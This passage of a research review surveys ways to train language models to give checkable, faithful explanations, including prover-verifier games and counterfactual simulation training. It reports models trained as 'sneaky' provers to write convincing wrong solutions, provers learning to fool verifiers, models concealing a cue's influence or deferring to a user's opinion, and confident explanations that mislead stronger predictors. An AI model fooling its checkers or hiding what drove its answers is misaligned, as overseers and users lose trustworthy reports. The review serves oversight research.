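Cross-checking helped on mathematics, where a wrong calculation often makes the answers disagree. It did not reliably help with facts, perhaps because a model may repeat the same false claim in every answer. The models were also often confident in their wrong answers, so making them sound less sure of only their least confident answers seldom raised the balanced score by more than 0.02. Hedging every answer usually worked about as well.

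Raters also became somewhat more suspicious of answers, which the average doesn't show. With cross-checking, they correctly judged about 11 percentage points more of Llama 3.1's wrong competition answers but 3 to 4 points fewer of its right ones. At those rates, cross-checking would improve raters' overall accuracy if half the answers were wrong but reduce it if only 5% were.

These results show that the added information is useful, but not that it has to be part of an explanation. A rater might do just as well with the original justification and a line saying that three of five other answers disagreed. When outside fact-checks come from a stronger model, a reader with access to that model could ask it the question directly. A future study could include both alternatives as simple controls, and it should also use human raters, since all these gains come from AI raters.

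### Training a model to convince a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this goal, rewarding it only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

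In the team's alternative, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover's instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns most for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that do. The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for similar attempts:

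| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scores 2 above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, scores 2 above average | −2 | +2 |
| Scores below average | −1 | −1 |

After each round, the team trains a new verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, including those from earlier provers. The sneaky prover supplies wrong answers that a confident style, like the one in the first example, could make convincing. It has to write like the helpful prover, because a verifier that learns to tell the two apart by style doesn't learn to find mistakes. Early on, even a very small model could tell them apart this way almost perfectly.

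For the main test with people, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements, half of them on wrong solutions. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions from the model before training, and the trained model solved considerably more problems. It solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the team calls a "legibility tax". The game therefore prevented the loss of checkability that ordinary training would have caused, but it did not make solutions easier to check than they were before training.

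The team also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the prover eventually found ways to fool the verifier, and the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Training new verifiers on these failures made them harder to fool, but in a pilot study, people's judgments of the solutions did not become more accurate from one round to the next. Only ten people took part in the pilot, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The evidence that the sneaky prover increasingly fooled people comes from the same pilot.

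The method needs problems with known answers and a verifier of suitable size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating solving from explaining might avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this design. A solver works out the problem in rough notes, so it can concentrate on accuracy, and a faithful "translator" turns the notes into a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one. The faithful translator must also reproduce the solver's mistakes, and its clear solution helps the reader only if those mistakes remain visible.

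### Training a model to be predictable

An explanation can also earn a reward by helping someone predict the model's other answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this to the reasoning a model writes before it answers:

1. Add a cue to a two-option question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
2. Put the question to the model with and without the cue.
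3. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the target model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the target model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not. Cases where the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right count five times as much.

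In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but did not admit that it had influenced the answer. After training, the model first supported the opposite answer in its reasoning, then said it would adjust its response to match the user's view. A reader can now predict how the model would have answered if the user hadn't given an opinion. The model still defers to the user because training rewards it for disclosing an influence, not for resisting it.

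The reward can even encourage the model to follow cues. The simulator seldom predicts that a cue has changed the answer, so the model can get the fivefold weight by following a cue and disclosing this in its explanation. Hase and Potts found that a larger weight could make the model follow cues more often, and they chose five partly to prevent this.

The simulator's score was the geometric mean of two rates: the share of real influences it detected and the share of other cases in which it correctly found no influence. On exam questions, training raised this score by 35 points, while describing the test in a model's instructions raised it by only about 11. The training also worked on new cues and new sets of questions, but it barely helped with cues that argued against an option, where the score rose from 53% to 57%.

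The gains were much smaller when another model wrote varied follow-up questions instead of adding and removing cues. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on questions about logic and ethics and not at all on general exam questions. The reason may be that the model writing the explanations could not predict what the follow-up questions would change. In a further experiment where the cue appeared only in the altered question, the model had no information about which cue to discuss and seemed to choose one at random.

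On two of the question sets, the simulator improved as much when it saw only the original answer, without the explanation. Training had made the model's answers more consistent without making its reasoning more informative. An evaluator who compared accuracy after training with the no-explanation baseline from before training would wrongly credit the explanations for the improvement. Evaluators therefore need to measure that baseline again on the trained model.

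The main experiments also used the same AI model as the simulator in training and testing, so the reasoning may suit that model better than other readers. In Hong and Roth's study, people gained far less from explanations than AI predictors did, so we can't infer from these results how much people would benefit.

### When trained explanations mislead better predictors

The August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues tested training on less artificial material. An AI investigator edited conversations to find what had caused unexpected replies from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The team then trained each model to give those causes when explaining its replies.

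They then gave the trained explanations to five predictors, which had to judge whether new edits would change a reply. The explanations helped the weakest predictors and misled the strongest. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations' confident, specific claims, which were often wrong. If an explanation points to the right prediction 65% of the time, following it helps a predictor that is right 55% of the time on its own but hurts one that is right 80% of the time. A developer who tested the explanations only on a weak predictor would therefore conclude that the training had worked.

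A second test used planted cues, which this training had not included. It measured how often each model attributed its answer to the cue, in 150 cases where the cue had changed the answer and 150 where it had not.

| Model and cue | Before training: cue mattered / did not | After training: cue mattered / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in exam question | 9% / 1% | 59% / 58% |
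| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in exam question | 38% / 3% | 70% / 29% |

After training, Qwen3-8B blamed the cue in 84% of the cases where it mattered, up from 1%. But it had learned to blame the cue whether or not it mattered, so that figure alone would be misleading. When the cue was the user's opinion, the larger model did learn to tell whether it had mattered. On exam questions, the larger model's overall accuracy rose only from about 68% to 71%, because it also blamed the cue much more often when the cue hadn't mattered.

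Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a particular edit would change their reply. This skill carried over to new conversations and to the planted cues, and on the new conversations the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. But someone has to think of the edit before asking about it, and at that point they could usually just try it. Naming a cause that the reader had not thought of is harder and more useful.

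### Testing trained explanations with people

Of these training methods, only the prover-verifier game has had a sizeable test with people. To check whether training has made explanations more useful, a developer could take a fixed set of the model's answers, half of them mistakes it made naturally, and have the model explain them both before and after training. One group of people would judge the answers alone, a second would also see the old explanations, and a third the new ones. Because all three groups would judge the same answers, differences between them couldn't come from the model's answers becoming more accurate. Reporting the results separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the new explanations helped people tell the two apart or only made them more likely to accept any answer.

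To test predictability, the three groups would instead predict how the trained model answers altered questions, including questions altered in ways not used in training. AI predictors can cheaply do a first round of this test, as long as they vary in strength and none of them supplied the training reward.

The developer can use such a study as an independent check only once. If the developer changes the reward because of the results, the participants' judgements become part of the training, and testing the next version requires new participants and new questions.
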